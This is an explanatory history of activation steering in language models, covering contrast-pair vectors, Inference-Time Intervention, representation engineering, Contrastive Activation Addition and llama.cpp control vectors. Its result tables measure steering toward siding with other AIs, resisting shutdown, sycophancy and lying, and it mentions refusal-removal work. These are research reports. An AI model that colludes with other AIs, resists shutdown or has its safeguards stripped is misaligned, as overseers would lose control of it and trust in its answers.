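That is exactly the direction of the mean difference. With one example on each side, it is the direction of a contrast-pair vector.

This makes the forum method closely related to Nanda's probes. It applies less to Subramani's method, which runs gradient descent back through the language model towards a particular output. It also gives no reason to expect that stopping after one step would work as well as it did. jsteinhardt was right about the origin of the idea, and Turner didn't contest the longer comment. He thanked jsteinhardt and said it would probably improve the post and the coming paper.

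### Reviewing in public

One commenter proposed treating a LessWrong post as a submission to a journal rather than a finished paper, so that comments like "you missed X" would show the review process working as it should. Another thought it silly to hold forum posts to a journal's standard. During the discussion, Turner moved the post's related work out of the footnotes, removed a confusing break, and added subheadings and a paragraph on task arithmetic. Other readers also supplied references, including researchers who pointed to related papers from their own groups.

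One of the readers who ran experiments tested whether the love vector needed "Hate" subtracted, generating text both ways and judging it blind. The reader found "Love" alone more loving 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" more loving 12 times, and the two tied on coherence. A team member replied that the evidence for pairing had come from other early tests, but couldn't cite an experiment offhand.

Another reader found the French vector that the team had failed to find. The reader took three English sentences from Wikipedia and made versions of each that switched into French at successive points, then added the activations of every mixed sentence and subtracted those of the English original. With all 56 additions, the smallest GPT-2 drifted into something resembling French. A team member tried the same vectors on GPT-2-XL, which switched to French fairly quickly when they were added at layer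 20, though its French wasn't very coherent either.

Journal reviewers rarely do this much, or this soon. But the forum had no editor who could require the comparison with task arithmetic, and anyone who read only the post and the first enthusiastic comments could easily have missed how much earlier academic work there was.

Who gets credit also depends on which publication date counts. Dan H argued that the usual standard is the date on which a full-length paper first appears as a preprint, since otherwise people would rush out fragments to claim priority. By that rule, *Inference-Time Intervention*, an independent paper on steering models towards truthful answers, came before the August 2023 paper from Turner's team, although the team's forum post was earlier than both. One commenter also said that hobbyists using the image generator Stable Diffusion had been adding and subtracting models'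 weights since October 2022, two months before the task arithmetic paper.

Turner's group has described steering both as its own invention and as the work of earlier researchers. The 2023 post presented "activation engineering" as the team's own term. In the 2024 version of the paper, Turner and colleagues credited Subramani's and Hernandez's groups with pioneering activation engineering, and described their own contribution as controlling it with natural language. Yet when recruiting through MATS, Turner's group listed steering vectors among the new methods it had created.

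## How averaging made the technique repeatable

The forum team built each vector from a single pair of phrases, and nobody could tell in advance which pairs would work. Over the rest of 2023, several groups replaced the single pair with a set of examples, from a handful to several thousand. This change made steering a procedure that other people could follow, and software libraries later implemented this version.

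### Why many pairs work better than one

When we subtract one input's activations from another's, the result contains the property we want, along with everything else that sets those two inputs apart. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in how common they are and in which phrases they tend to begin. We can write the difference for the i-th pair as

d_i = s + n_i

where s is the signal, which is the same for every pair, and n_i is that pair's noise. Suppose the signal has length 1 and the noise has length 3, at right angles to the signal. (In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles.) By Pythagoras, the difference has length √(1 + 9), or about 3.16. Its cosine with the true direction is 1/3.16, or 0.32, where 1 would mean that the two point the same way and 0 that they are unrelated.

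Now average over N pairs. The signal still has length 1. The noise vectors point in different directions and mostly cancel, so their average has a length of about 3/√N. This gives

cosine = 1 / √(1 + 9/N)

With ten pairs the cosine is 0.73. With a hundred, the remaining noise has length 0.3 and the cosine is 0.96. A thousand pairs give a cosine of more than 0.99, so most of the improvement comes from the first hundred.

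Suppose we scale each vector so that it moves the model one unit towards the property. The single-pair vector also moves the model three units in irrelevant directions, while the hundred-pair vector moves it only 0.3 units in irrelevant directions. Text becomes incoherent when the total disturbance gets too large, so we can apply the hundred-pair vector more strongly.

The calculation assumes that the noise is independent from pair to pair, which is often false. As with White's smile vector, averaging more pairs does not remove a consistent difference between the two sides, such as a difference in length.

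Averaging also keeps anything that the model adds to all its activations. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, describe each activation as

x_i = α_i f + b + v_i

where f is the direction of the property, α_i is how strongly the i-th example shows it, v_i is noise, and b is an offset that the model's activations share whatever the text is about. In a contrast pair, the subtraction removes b. But someone who wants a model to write fantasy has no obvious opposite of fantasy to subtract. Jorgensen and colleagues subtract the average activation over general text instead, so the user needs only examples of the desired behaviour.

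Jorgensen and colleagues tested the effect of centring by listing the words that GPT-2-XL associates most closely with each vector. Without centring, the vectors for science fiction and for sports gave the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, the fantasy vector gave "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". On six small tasks, such as naming a country's capital, centring the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy at one layer from 29.2% to 45.7%. Centring didn't help at every layer, and the size of the offset didn't predict where it would.

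### Inference-Time Intervention

In June 2023, a month after the forum post, Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard published *Inference-Time Intervention*, a method that used averages from the start. They trained probes on LLaMA-7B's activations to tell true answers from false ones, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The probes were right about 40 percentage points more often than the model's own answers. The activations seemed to contain information about what was true that the model wasn't using when it wrote.

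Their method works on attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads, which draw on earlier tokens in different ways and add their own outputs to the residual stream. The group ran the model on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false, recorded each head's output at the last token, and trained a separate probe on each head. Many of the probes did no better than chance, but the best one was 83.3% accurate.

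They then kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and left the others alone. For each chosen head, they subtracted the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones, which gave a direction θ. They also measured the standard deviation σ of the head's activations along θ. Whenever the model generates a token, the method adds

α σ θ

to the head's output, where α is a strength that the user sets. They settled on 15. Scaling by σ means that α counts standard deviations, so one setting suits heads whose activations differ in size.

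"Inference-Time Intervention" compared steering along the difference of means with steering along the directions of probes that had already been trained. The score multiplied the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model couldn't score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Unsteered LLaMA-7B scored 30.5%. Steering along a random direction gave 31.2%, the probes' directions 34.8%, and the mean difference 42.3%.

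jsteinhardt pointed out that averaging amounts to one step of training a probe, and here that one step did better than training the probe to the end. A plausible reason is that a probe learns whatever best distinguishes the two groups, which may not be the best way to move an activation from one group to the other.

The direction also stabilized quickly. As Li and colleagues added examples, the gain in truthfulness soon levelled off, as the formula for the cosine would suggest.

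In the headline result, steering raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, steering raised LLaMA-7B's score to 43.5%, which was more than fine-tuning achieved (36.1%) but less than putting worked examples in the prompt (49.5%). Combining the examples with steering gave 51.4%. The same directions also raised scores on three other sets of factual questions by between 1.5 and 5 percentage points, so the effect wasn't confined to the questions used to find them.

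### Representation engineering

In October 2023, Zou, Phan and 19 co-authors from nine institutions proposed a broader programme in *Representation Engineering*, which aimed to read concepts in a model's activations as well as control them. They distinguished this from the forum team's activation engineering, which applies vectors to a model but does not use them to monitor it.

Linear artificial tomography, a procedure named after brain scanning, finds a direction in three steps. The first step is to write a task that makes the model attend to the concept. For truthfulness, the task shows the model a statement and asks about "the amount of truthfulness" in it, leaving the answer blank. The second step is to run the task on a set of statements, typically between 5 and 128, and record the activations at the last token each time, just before the model would answer.

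The third step is to pair the recordings, subtract one from the other in each pair, and run principal component analysis on the differences to find the direction along which they vary most. Zou and colleagues call this direction the reading vector.

Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average. If every difference runs from less honest to more honest, the average contains the signal, and subtracting it removes the signal. When Zou and colleagues extract behaviours such as honesty, they therefore flip the sign of every other difference. The signal then appears as s in half of the differences and −s in the other half, so its average is zero but its variance is large.

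The sign of the result is arbitrary, since v and −v describe the same line, so it takes a few labelled examples to determine which end is the truthful one. The pairs themselves need no labels, whereas a mean difference requires them because s and −s average to zero.

Principal component analysis and the mean difference also fail under different conditions. In the earlier example, the noise has length 3 and the signal has length 1. If the noise is spread over thousands of dimensions, it varies little along any one of them, and the first principal component is the signal. But if all of the noise lies along a single line, for example because some statements are much longer than others, that line has nine times the signal's variance and principal component analysis returns the noise. The mean difference would still converge on the signal, provided statement length was unrelated to the labels.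 In practice the two methods often give similar vectors, and most later work on steering uses the mean difference.

Reading a concept means taking the dot product of its vector with the model's current activations. On TruthfulQA, the researchers picked the answer whose activations scored highest for truthfulness. Averaged over three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, this was right about 60% of the time with the better sets of statements, compared with 32.3% for the usual method of picking the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words got 47.2%, so roughly half of the gain didn't require reading its activations.

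A high score of this kind shows only a correlation. Zou and colleagues recommend three further tests: changing the activations to see whether behaviour changes, removing the direction to see whether the ability disappears, and putting it back to see whether the ability returns. They also warn that a direction that detects a concept well may not control it.

For control, they used three operations:

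- Adding or subtracting the vector, as the forum team did.
- Adding it with the sign that the activation already has along v, which amplifies whichever tendency is present.
- Projecting it out, h' = h − (h·v / |v|²) v, which leaves the activation with no component along v.

"Representation Engineering" (Zou et al., 2023) describes a weakness of fixed reading vectors: they push every input the same way. The researchers got stronger effects by running each new input with two opposed prompts and using the difference in activations, but this requires extra runs of the model for every input. To avoid those runs, they trained small add-on weights to reproduce the effect, which in practice is a form of fine-tuning with activations as the target. Their honesty interventions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 18.1 percentage points.

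### From sycophancy posts to a conference paper

The most common baseline method in later steering research began as a summer project. Nina Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky, was working under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic in the MATS programme. In a LessWrong post, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* (2023), she described running the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 5,000 questions in which an imaginary person states an opinion and asks whether the model agrees. She ran each question once with the flattering answer attached and once with the other answer, then averaged the differences in activations at layer 29 of 32. This took about half an hour on one data-centre GPU.

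The questions were about opinions, but adding the vector also made the model repeat more misconceptions on TruthfulQA, and subtracting it made the model more accurate. With the vector added, the model said that being hit by a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill you, but with the vector subtracted, it said you would be fine. Panickssery inferred that agreeing with people's opinions and repeating popular falsehoods share a cause. Oddly, the vector had a weaker effect on new questions designed to elicit sycophancy than on TruthfulQA.

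On 9 August, Panickssery posted *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* (2023), which applied the method to Llama 2 Chat, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. With the vector added, the model responded favorably to the idea of eating only dessert at every meal, and at one layer it called 2 + 2 = 5 an absolute truth. Subtracting the vector occasionally caused factual errors too, because it made the model more disagreeable in general.

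More short posts that month covered how to inspect the datasets and how to use steering to expose hidden flaws in models. Panickssery then began working with Turner's MATS group. Turner credited her with the idea to use a whole dataset of contrast pairs, and said the Harvard group had independently derived nearly the same technique. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) collected the results in December, and the language-technology conference ACL published the 2024 version.

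Contrastive Activation Addition, or CAA, uses multiple-choice questions with two options. One of them tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents. Option A is yes and option B is no. To measure corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or change, the positive version of the text ends with the letter A and the negative version ends with B. Nothing else differs. The vector at layer L is

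v = (1/|D|) Σ [ a_L(p, c⁺) − a_L(p, c⁻) ]

where D is the set of questions, p is the text of one question, c⁺ and c⁻ are the letters for and against the behaviour, and a_L is the activation at that letter.

Changing only the last letter removes most of the noise before any averaging starts. The activations at that letter still carry information about behaviours such as corrigibility. When the researchers let the model keep writing after the letter, it usually justified the choice, so the activations already reflect the position it is about to defend. They also reflect which letter it was, and averaging cancels this difference only if the answer that matches the behaviour is sometimes A and sometimes B. In the earliest layers, the activations separated only by letter. About a third of the way through the layers, they began to separate by behaviour as well, and for refusal this happened suddenly,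 at layer 10 of the 7B model.

When the model answers a new question, CAA adds the steering vector v at every position after the user's prompt. Making a vector took under five minutes on one rented GPU.

### What CAA did to Llama 2

The group tested seven behaviours on the 7B and 13B Chat models. They built each vector from between 290 and 1,000 questions and tested it on 50 others. They tried every layer. Layer 13 and those next to it worked best in the smaller model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the larger one. The table gives the average probability the 13B model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, with the vector applied at layer 13. The last two columns use a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, that asks for the behaviour.

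| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added | System prompt only | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Accepting shutdown | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
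| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

(The paper calls the fifth behaviour "survival instinct", but its prompts and scoring instructions treat a high score as willingness to be switched off.)

Steering changed corrigibility a lot in both directions. Sycophancy, where the project had started, fell slightly whether the group added or subtracted the vector. The vector alone did better than the system prompt alone on four behaviours and worse on three. Using the vector with the prompt did better than the prompt alone on five of the seven.

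The prompts were only a sentence or two long, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that better ones might have had more effect. An earlier, even weaker comparison put example answers in the prompt, and examples meant to discourage sycophancy appeared to increase it in the larger model. When readers pointed this out, Panickssery agreed the criticism was fair, since nobody had chosen those examples for their effect.

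People rarely want a chatbot to answer multiple-choice questions, so the group also removed the options, let the models write freely, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 0 to 10. The two tests didn't always agree. In the 7B model, the refusal vector moved the multiple-choice probability from 0.74 down to 0.42 and up to 0.89, but the written scores stayed between 4.60 and 4.62. The sycophancy vector moved the written score from 0.58 down to 0.26 and up to 1.26, although the multiple-choice probability had again fallen in both steering directions. A test that uses only one format can therefore miss an effect, or find one that doesn't carry over to ordinary use. Researchers later ran larger tests of CAA's reliability.

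Researchers nonetheless adopted CAA to reduce sycophancy, and *Playing Devil's Advocate*, a 2026 conference paper, calls it the standard mitigation. The paper also reports that CAA makes models less accurate when the user is right, while the alternative tested in the paper does not. This side effect resembles the disagreeableness that Panickssery noticed in August 2023.

The group checked for side effects with MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, cut down to 570 questions with two options each. The unsteered 13B model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered models ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. The paper describes this as no significant effect. But chance is 0.5 with two options, so the fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removed nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. That fall came from subtracting the hallucination vector, which is what a developer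 would want to do. Most of the other changes were small.

### Does it beat fine-tuning?

The argument about fine-tuning began in August, under Panickssery's second post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*. Turner wrote that steering seemed to have reduced sycophancy beyond what Meta's training had achieved, and asked whether Anthropic could compute such a vector for Claude and subtract it. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, asked how anyone knew that fine-tuning couldn't do the same. He wrote that Meta had probably never trained against obvious sycophancy, and that the sycophancy would have gone away if it had. Turner answered that he had meant only that steering improved on what Meta did. He expected the benefits of the two methods to add up.

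On 2 January 2024, Panickssery, Schulz and colleagues (2024) announced in *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* that a single sycophancy vector outperformed supervised fine-tuning. For the comparison, they trained layer 15 of the 7B model to prefer the sycophantic answer letter on the multiple-choice questions used to make the vector. On new questions of the same kind, the fine-tuned model chose as intended more than 95% of the time. Claude 2 then judged free-form answers. Alex Turner, who wrote the post, reports that 8% of the original model's answers were sycophantic, compared with 12.5% after fine-tuning, 22% with the vector, and 32.5% with both. When the goal was to reduce sycophancy, fine-tuning lowered the rate to 2% and the vector lowered it to 1%.

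Commenters objected that the baseline fine-tuned the model on single letters and then measured how far the training carried over to its writing, when the natural way to change how a model writes is to fine-tune it on writing. For reducing sycophancy, which is what people actually want, both methods came so close to zero that the data couldn't show which worked better. One commenter noted that CAA gives every answer equal weight, while this kind of fine-tuning does not, and thought that giving more weight in training to answers the model initially assigned low probability might capture much of CAA's advantage. Another suggestion was to fine-tune on the contrast pairs, using an existing method that learns by comparing better and worse answers.

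Turner replied that once fine-tuning had brought sycophancy close to zero, steering had nothing left to remove, and offered to repeat the test with harder questions. The January post had already argued that fine-tuning was a different kind of operation from steering, not a failing one. The mathematics supports part of this. Fine-tuning raises the probability p of the target letter by reducing −log p, and the gradient on that letter's score is proportional to 1 − p. Once the model chooses that letter with near certainty, more training on the question barely changes the model. CAA makes the model process both letters regardless of which it would have chosen, so it can still extract a vector as long as the activations differ between the two cases. In the comments, Turner compared this to a person who always turns towards the doughnut shop. Rewarding the turn again teaches the person nothing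 new, but their mood near the shop still differs from their mood far from it, and that difference could be added at any time.

This explains how steering could add something to fine-tuning. It doesn't show that steering is better, and the paper's own results suggest that it usually wasn't. They cover all seven behaviours in the 7B model, with GPT-4 scoring the written answers from 0 to 10:

| Behaviour | Original model | Vector added | Fine-tuned | Both |
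|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Accepting shutdown | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

Fine-tuning raised the score more than the vector did for five of the seven behaviours, and lowered it more for four when the aim was suppression. The vector's clearest advantage was on sycophancy, which the paper attributes to fine-tuning not generalising from multiple choice to free writing. But the fine-tuned model picked the sycophantic answer on only 44% of new multiple-choice questions, which is below chance, so it had apparently not learned the behaviour even in that format. The paper acknowledges that nobody tuned the learning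 rate or the length of training, and that CAA would add less to a better-tuned baseline.

There is somewhat better evidence that steering adds to the effect of fine-tuning. For three behaviours, the vector pushed a fine-tuned model further in both directions. Greenblatt came to accept that steering sometimes gets more out of a small set of examples than ordinary fine-tuning does, but he still doubted that it would add much to a model thoroughly trained on good data. Turner had ended the January post expecting the technique to work as well on the most advanced models, but later marked that passage "I was wrong!"

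Research since then has made steering and fine-tuning look more alike. When the training is narrow, much of what fine-tuning does may amount to adding a vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines cases where narrow fine-tuning has surprisingly broad effects, and finds that adding a steering vector can explain them. One way to obtain the vector is to average what LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, adds to the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences*, a 2026 conference paper, compares a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, and finds signs of the training data even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Adila and Cooper's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025) describes steering methods that learn their interventions by training, one of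 which can match LoRA with 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters.

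## How code, training programmes and people carried the method

By the end of 2023, anyone with an open-weight model and a set of contrast pairs could steer the model by following a published method, but most people still had to write the code themselves. Over the next year, volunteers implemented the method in free software. Some of the people who ran the first experiments took jobs at AI companies, while newcomers tried the method and posted their results on LessWrong.

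### A vector in about a minute

The forum team's notebooks ran on GPT-2, which was already old and could only continue text. Zou and colleagues also released their code, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. In January 2024, the programmer Theia Vogel turned part of it into repeng, a small Python library for newer chat models. Vogel, who writes online as vgel, explained the library in a blog post, *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, which credits the representation engineering paper and mentions the GPT-2-XL work only in a parenthesis.

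Vogel uses the term "control vector" for what is really a set of steering vectors, one for each layer. Making one takes four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that ask for opposite characters. For honesty, one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other says "untruthful" instead. Both then begin the same statement, such as "The Earth". The statements come from about 300 simple facts, each cut off at many different points, so a short list yields a lot of pairs.
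2. Run the model on every prompt and save the activations at the last token, in every layer.
3. Subtract the activations for one prompt in each pair from those for the other.
4. In each layer, run principal component analysis on these differences, as Zou and colleagues did, and keep the main direction.

In Vogel's example, the second step took 48 seconds and the fourth took 20. The model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model with about 7 billion weights. Vogel asked it what someone should tell their boss after a late party made them late for work, and added the honesty vector at different strengths.

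| Coefficient | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | Repeats a phrase about a global pandemic |
| 2 | Would be honest, apologise and explain the situation |
| 0 | Apologises, and blames the late night on "unforeseen circumstances" |
| −0.3 | Apologises for staying out too late at a social gathering |
| −1.5 | Claims that the party was a work event |
| −2 | Claims that the sky was green and that it went out on the moon |

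The answers mostly become less honest as the coefficient falls, although the one at −0.3 is arguably more candid than the unsteered one. These are single answers to one question, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how well it works. Vogel also found that prompting the model to be untruthful produced much the same kind of lie as a coefficient of −1.5. The vector's advantage was that its strength could be adjusted separately from the prompt, whereas it isn't obvious how to word a prompt so that the model lies slightly less.

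Another vector contrasted "lazy" with "hardworking". Asked how to reverse a list in Python, the unsteered model gave two methods but an example of only one. Adding the lazy vector reduced the answer to one method, and subtracting it produced examples of both. The effect is small, and Vogel suggested that pairs built from coding questions would work better than the general text used here.

The honesty vector also had an effect that Vogel couldn't explain. When asked whether someone who wants to know how to avoid going to prison has honest intentions, the model said yes with the vector added and no with it subtracted, even though the vector came from prompts about how the model itself should behave. The vector may represent honesty as a topic, whoever is being honest, and make the model more honest only when the model is the one speaking. The maze experiments had similarly left it unclear whether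 steering changes what a network aims at or what it perceives.

Vogel's post reached programmers who didn't follow AI safety research. In February 2024, Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog for software developers, recommended it and called the vectors "surprisingly easy to both create and apply".

### Into llama.cpp

Many people use a free program called llama.cpp to run language models on their own computers. According to its change log, Vogel added control vectors on 15 March 2024, with Georgi Gerganov as co-author.

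The central part of that change, *llama : add support for control vectors*, takes only a few lines. When a layer has finished its computation, the program checks whether the user has supplied a vector for that layer, and adds it if so. Most of the remaining code loads the vectors and checks that they are the right size for the model. The user names a vector file when starting the program, and can also set its strength and the range of layers. If there are several vectors, the program multiplies each by its own strength and adds them up:

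v = c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + …

A user can therefore mix traits, although nothing in the program checks whether the vectors interfere with one another.

According to its package page, repeng can export vectors to llama.cpp, where they work with compressed versions of the model. Compression lets the model fit on an ordinary computer, so a person could borrow a large graphics card for a few minutes, make a vector, and then use it at home. The version of repeng described on the page couldn't make vectors for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network.

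Users soon had less need for repeng. On 15 June 2024, contributors gave llama.cpp its own tool, *cvector-generator*, which makes control vectors from a text file of positive prompts and another of negative prompts. It first used principal component analysis and gained a mean-difference option ten days later. Debian, a major Linux distribution, now includes the generator in the llama.cpp package in its development branch. A 2026 release of llama.cpp extended control vectors to the model families that still lacked them, so at least a few people were still maintaining the feature two years after Vogel's change.

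It is hard to tell how many people use control vectors, since neither program reports it, but some users have posted about them online. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, trollkotze shared modified code for both programs, along with advice on adapting Vogel's emotion example. Someone who writes fiction with a model had built sliders to adjust several control vectors, and asked for llama.cpp to accept a new setting without a restart. The request was listed on Good First Issue, a site that collects open tasks from software projects. Research on refusal also attracted people who wanted models without safeguards.

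Researchers relied less on shared software. Ostermann's group found in 2026 that researchers still mostly wrote their own code. Panickssery and colleagues had done the same for the CAA project, modifying Llama 2 directly through PyTorch, a general tool for neural networks, and publishing the result. Researchers probably wrote their own code because anyone who already knows PyTorch can add a vector in a few lines. Learning somebody else's library saves them little time, though it saves much more for a hobbyist who doesn't program in Python.

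### Mentors and employers

The mentoring programme MATS came closest to being a central organiser. It brought Turner together with Mini and Grietzer for the maze project, and Hubinger with Panickssery for the sycophancy project. Without those introductions, both projects might have happened later or not at all.

But there is little sign that MATS had a plan for steering. Turner credited Panickssery herself with the idea of using a whole dataset of contrast pairs. The programme also covers far more than steering. LessWrong's topic index lists 372 posts about MATS and 102 about activation engineering. Even if every steering post had come out of MATS, which is certainly not the case, steering would account for little more than a quarter of the MATS posts.

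The author list of the CAA paper shows how quickly people moved from a summer project into a company. One version of the paper lists Panickssery at Anthropic, which could steer its own unreleased models. Hubinger and Meg Tong also worked there. The other three authors were at Harvard, the University of Göttingen and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley.

Turner, the author at Berkeley, was posting by January 2025 about steering Gemini, Google's main language model, whose activations outsiders can't access. Two of his co-authors on the GPT-2-XL post kept publishing on the forum in 2023. Mini wrote a short piece about steering GPT-2, and David Udell wrote a long one about sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into a large dictionary of directions. Udell also edited the forum's definition of activation engineering.

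These moves mattered because a researcher who joins a company can try the same few lines of code on its best model. Companies also didn't need to buy or license anything, since they could read the papers or hire people who had already used the method.

### Counting the forum posts

LessWrong users tag posts by topic, which gives a rough record of who was working on steering there. The *Activation Engineering* tag lists 57 posts, the latest from September 2025. The list shows an author for 40 of them and leaves out the names on joint posts.

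| Year | Posts | Posts showing one author | Different authors of those posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 21 | 13 | 7 |
| 2024 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| 2025, to September | 13 | 11 | 10 |

The number of posts barely changed between 2023 and 2024, but the named authors were mostly different. In 2023, Panickssery wrote six of the 13 posts with a single named author. In 2024, 16 people wrote one each, and only one of them was also a named author in 2023. Across the whole list, 28 of the 32 named authors appear just once. This would fit with many people trying steering and few making it their main subject, although some may also have written joint posts.

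Many of the posts are small in scope. Five days after the GPT-2-XL post, Garrett Baker published a two-minute post about trying the method on a simple network that classifies handwritten digits, and four days later he published one on another small network. Judging by their titles, about 15 posts cover one behaviour or a few closely related ones. Four are about refusal and ways round it, three are about sycophancy, three are about truthfulness, and the others cover subjects such as bias and writing code. Readers gave them much less attention than the early experiments. The GPT-2-XL post has 439 points from readers' votes, while the median post on the list has 35.

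In August 2023, a user called ojorgensen posted about better ways of choosing what to subtract, and Jorgensen and his colleagues published their paper on mean-centring later that year. In September 2024, Bruce Lee posted about conditional steering, which applies a vector only when the input passes a separate check. The GPT-2-XL team had earlier tried to get conditional behaviour by putting the whole rule into one vector, but this had failed.

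The count is seriously incomplete. The topic index gives 102 posts under the same tag, so the list is missing at least 45, some of them presumably written after it ends. The Alignment Forum shares its tags with LessWrong, and a log on its *Activation Engineering* page shows users applying the tag by hand to their own and other people's posts. They may miss relevant posts or include irrelevant ones. One tagged post is about how models represent rare words, and another, with one point, is an essay on "recursive alignment" through emotion.

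More importantly, a forum count leaves out people who learned the method elsewhere. Vogel's tutorial was on a personal blog, and most academic work on steering never appeared on LessWrong. The apparent decline in 2025 therefore doesn't mean interest was falling. Ostermann's count of conference abstracts, in which steering took a growing share up to 2025, suggests the work had moved to conferences.

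### A route that bypassed the forum

Students could learn about steering without any contact with the forum. *Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024), a set of class notes from David Bau's interpretability lab at Northeastern University, traces the method's history through three papers, none of which is the GPT-2-XL work. The notes include discussion questions, such as whether it is better to steer particular attention heads or the whole residual stream.

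One of the three papers is the Harvard group's *Inference-Time Intervention*. Another is by Francesca Lucchetti and Arjun Guha, who study models that write code. They wanted to know why a model can correctly predict that a variable holds a string of text, for example, but get it wrong after someone renames the variable. They collected pairs of equivalent programs, one that the model gets right and one that it gets wrong, and averaged the differences in activations. Adding the resulting vector often corrected the model's prediction.

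Vectors made from Python code also corrected mistakes in TypeScript code, and vice versa. According to Loftus and colleagues, steering was about as effective as fine-tuning here. Lucchetti and Guha applied the forum team's basic operation to a problem that has little to do with AI safety. The result also fits the idea that steering works best when the model already has an ability but something in the prompt interferes with it.

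The third paper, *Representation Surgery* by Shashwat Singh, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, gives a mathematical reason for using the mean difference. Suppose we want to change the activations for one kind of text so that their average moves from μ to μ′, while disturbing them as little as possible. Let d(h) be the change we make to an activation h. The average of d(h) has to equal μ′ − μ. Since the average of a squared length is never smaller than the squared length of the average,

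average of |d(h)|² ≥ |μ′ − μ|²

The two sides are equal only when every activation gets the same change, d(h) = μ′ − μ. So adding the mean difference moves the average with the smallest overall change to the activations.

Moving the average doesn't guarantee that the model will behave as intended, because two groups of activations can have the same average and still differ in how they spread out. A more flexible classifier could then tell them apart. Singh and colleagues therefore derived a second method that matches the spread as well. It removed gender from a model's representations of people's biographies better than matching averages alone did. Both methods also made generated text less toxic, but neither beat the best existing methods.

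### In what sense the method became standard

By late 2026, researchers treated the mean difference as the default way to make a steering vector. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, call it "the standard recipe" and cite the CAA paper among others. They take the recipe as given and try to automate the tedious part, writing the contrasting prompts.

Their prompts are lists of clues, like those in a word-guessing game. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", one list might contain "money, finance, teller, account" and the other "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The shared clues keep both lists on the same subject, and the other clues should capture the difference between the two words. Another language model writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and about 130 remain after a series of filters.

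On Llama 3.1 8B, an AI judge scored how well the resulting vectors brought out the target word, from 0 to 2. In sentences that already called for that word, they averaged 1.28. Vectors made by subtracting the words' fixed vectors, much as Mikolov's group did in 2013, averaged 0.43. These subtracted vectors also did more harm to unrelated text, raising its perplexity by 1.42, compared with 0.08 for the others. This agrees with the GPT-2-XL team's smaller test of raw word vectors.

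Researchers also compare new methods with CAA. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, by researchers at the AI company Tavus and two universities, tests a new method against six others, including CAA, labelled as the standard mean-difference direction, and a method from the representation engineering paper. The new method beat CAA by 75% to 151% on AxBench, a benchmark for steering. CAA is therefore a standard baseline, like simple regression in statistics. Researchers are expected to compare their work with it and hope to improve on it.

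*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, a 2026 conference paper by Ayyub and Strand, also compares its method with CAA. The method looks for directions in which a small push at one layer causes the largest change at a later layer. If J is the matrix that describes how small changes pass from the earlier layer to the later one, these directions are the unit vectors v that make |Jv| largest. Finding the top few takes about 15 forward passes. The method uses no contrast pairs, so the user learns what each direction does only after trying it.

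Ayyub and Strand also compare their method with MELBO, a slower method of the same kind. MELBO is named after "Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models", a LessWrong post from April 2024. Ayyub and Strand's method has its own forum post too, *Power Steering*. So three years after the GPT-2-XL post, some researchers were still publishing on the forum as well as at conferences, and academic papers were using forum methods as baselines.

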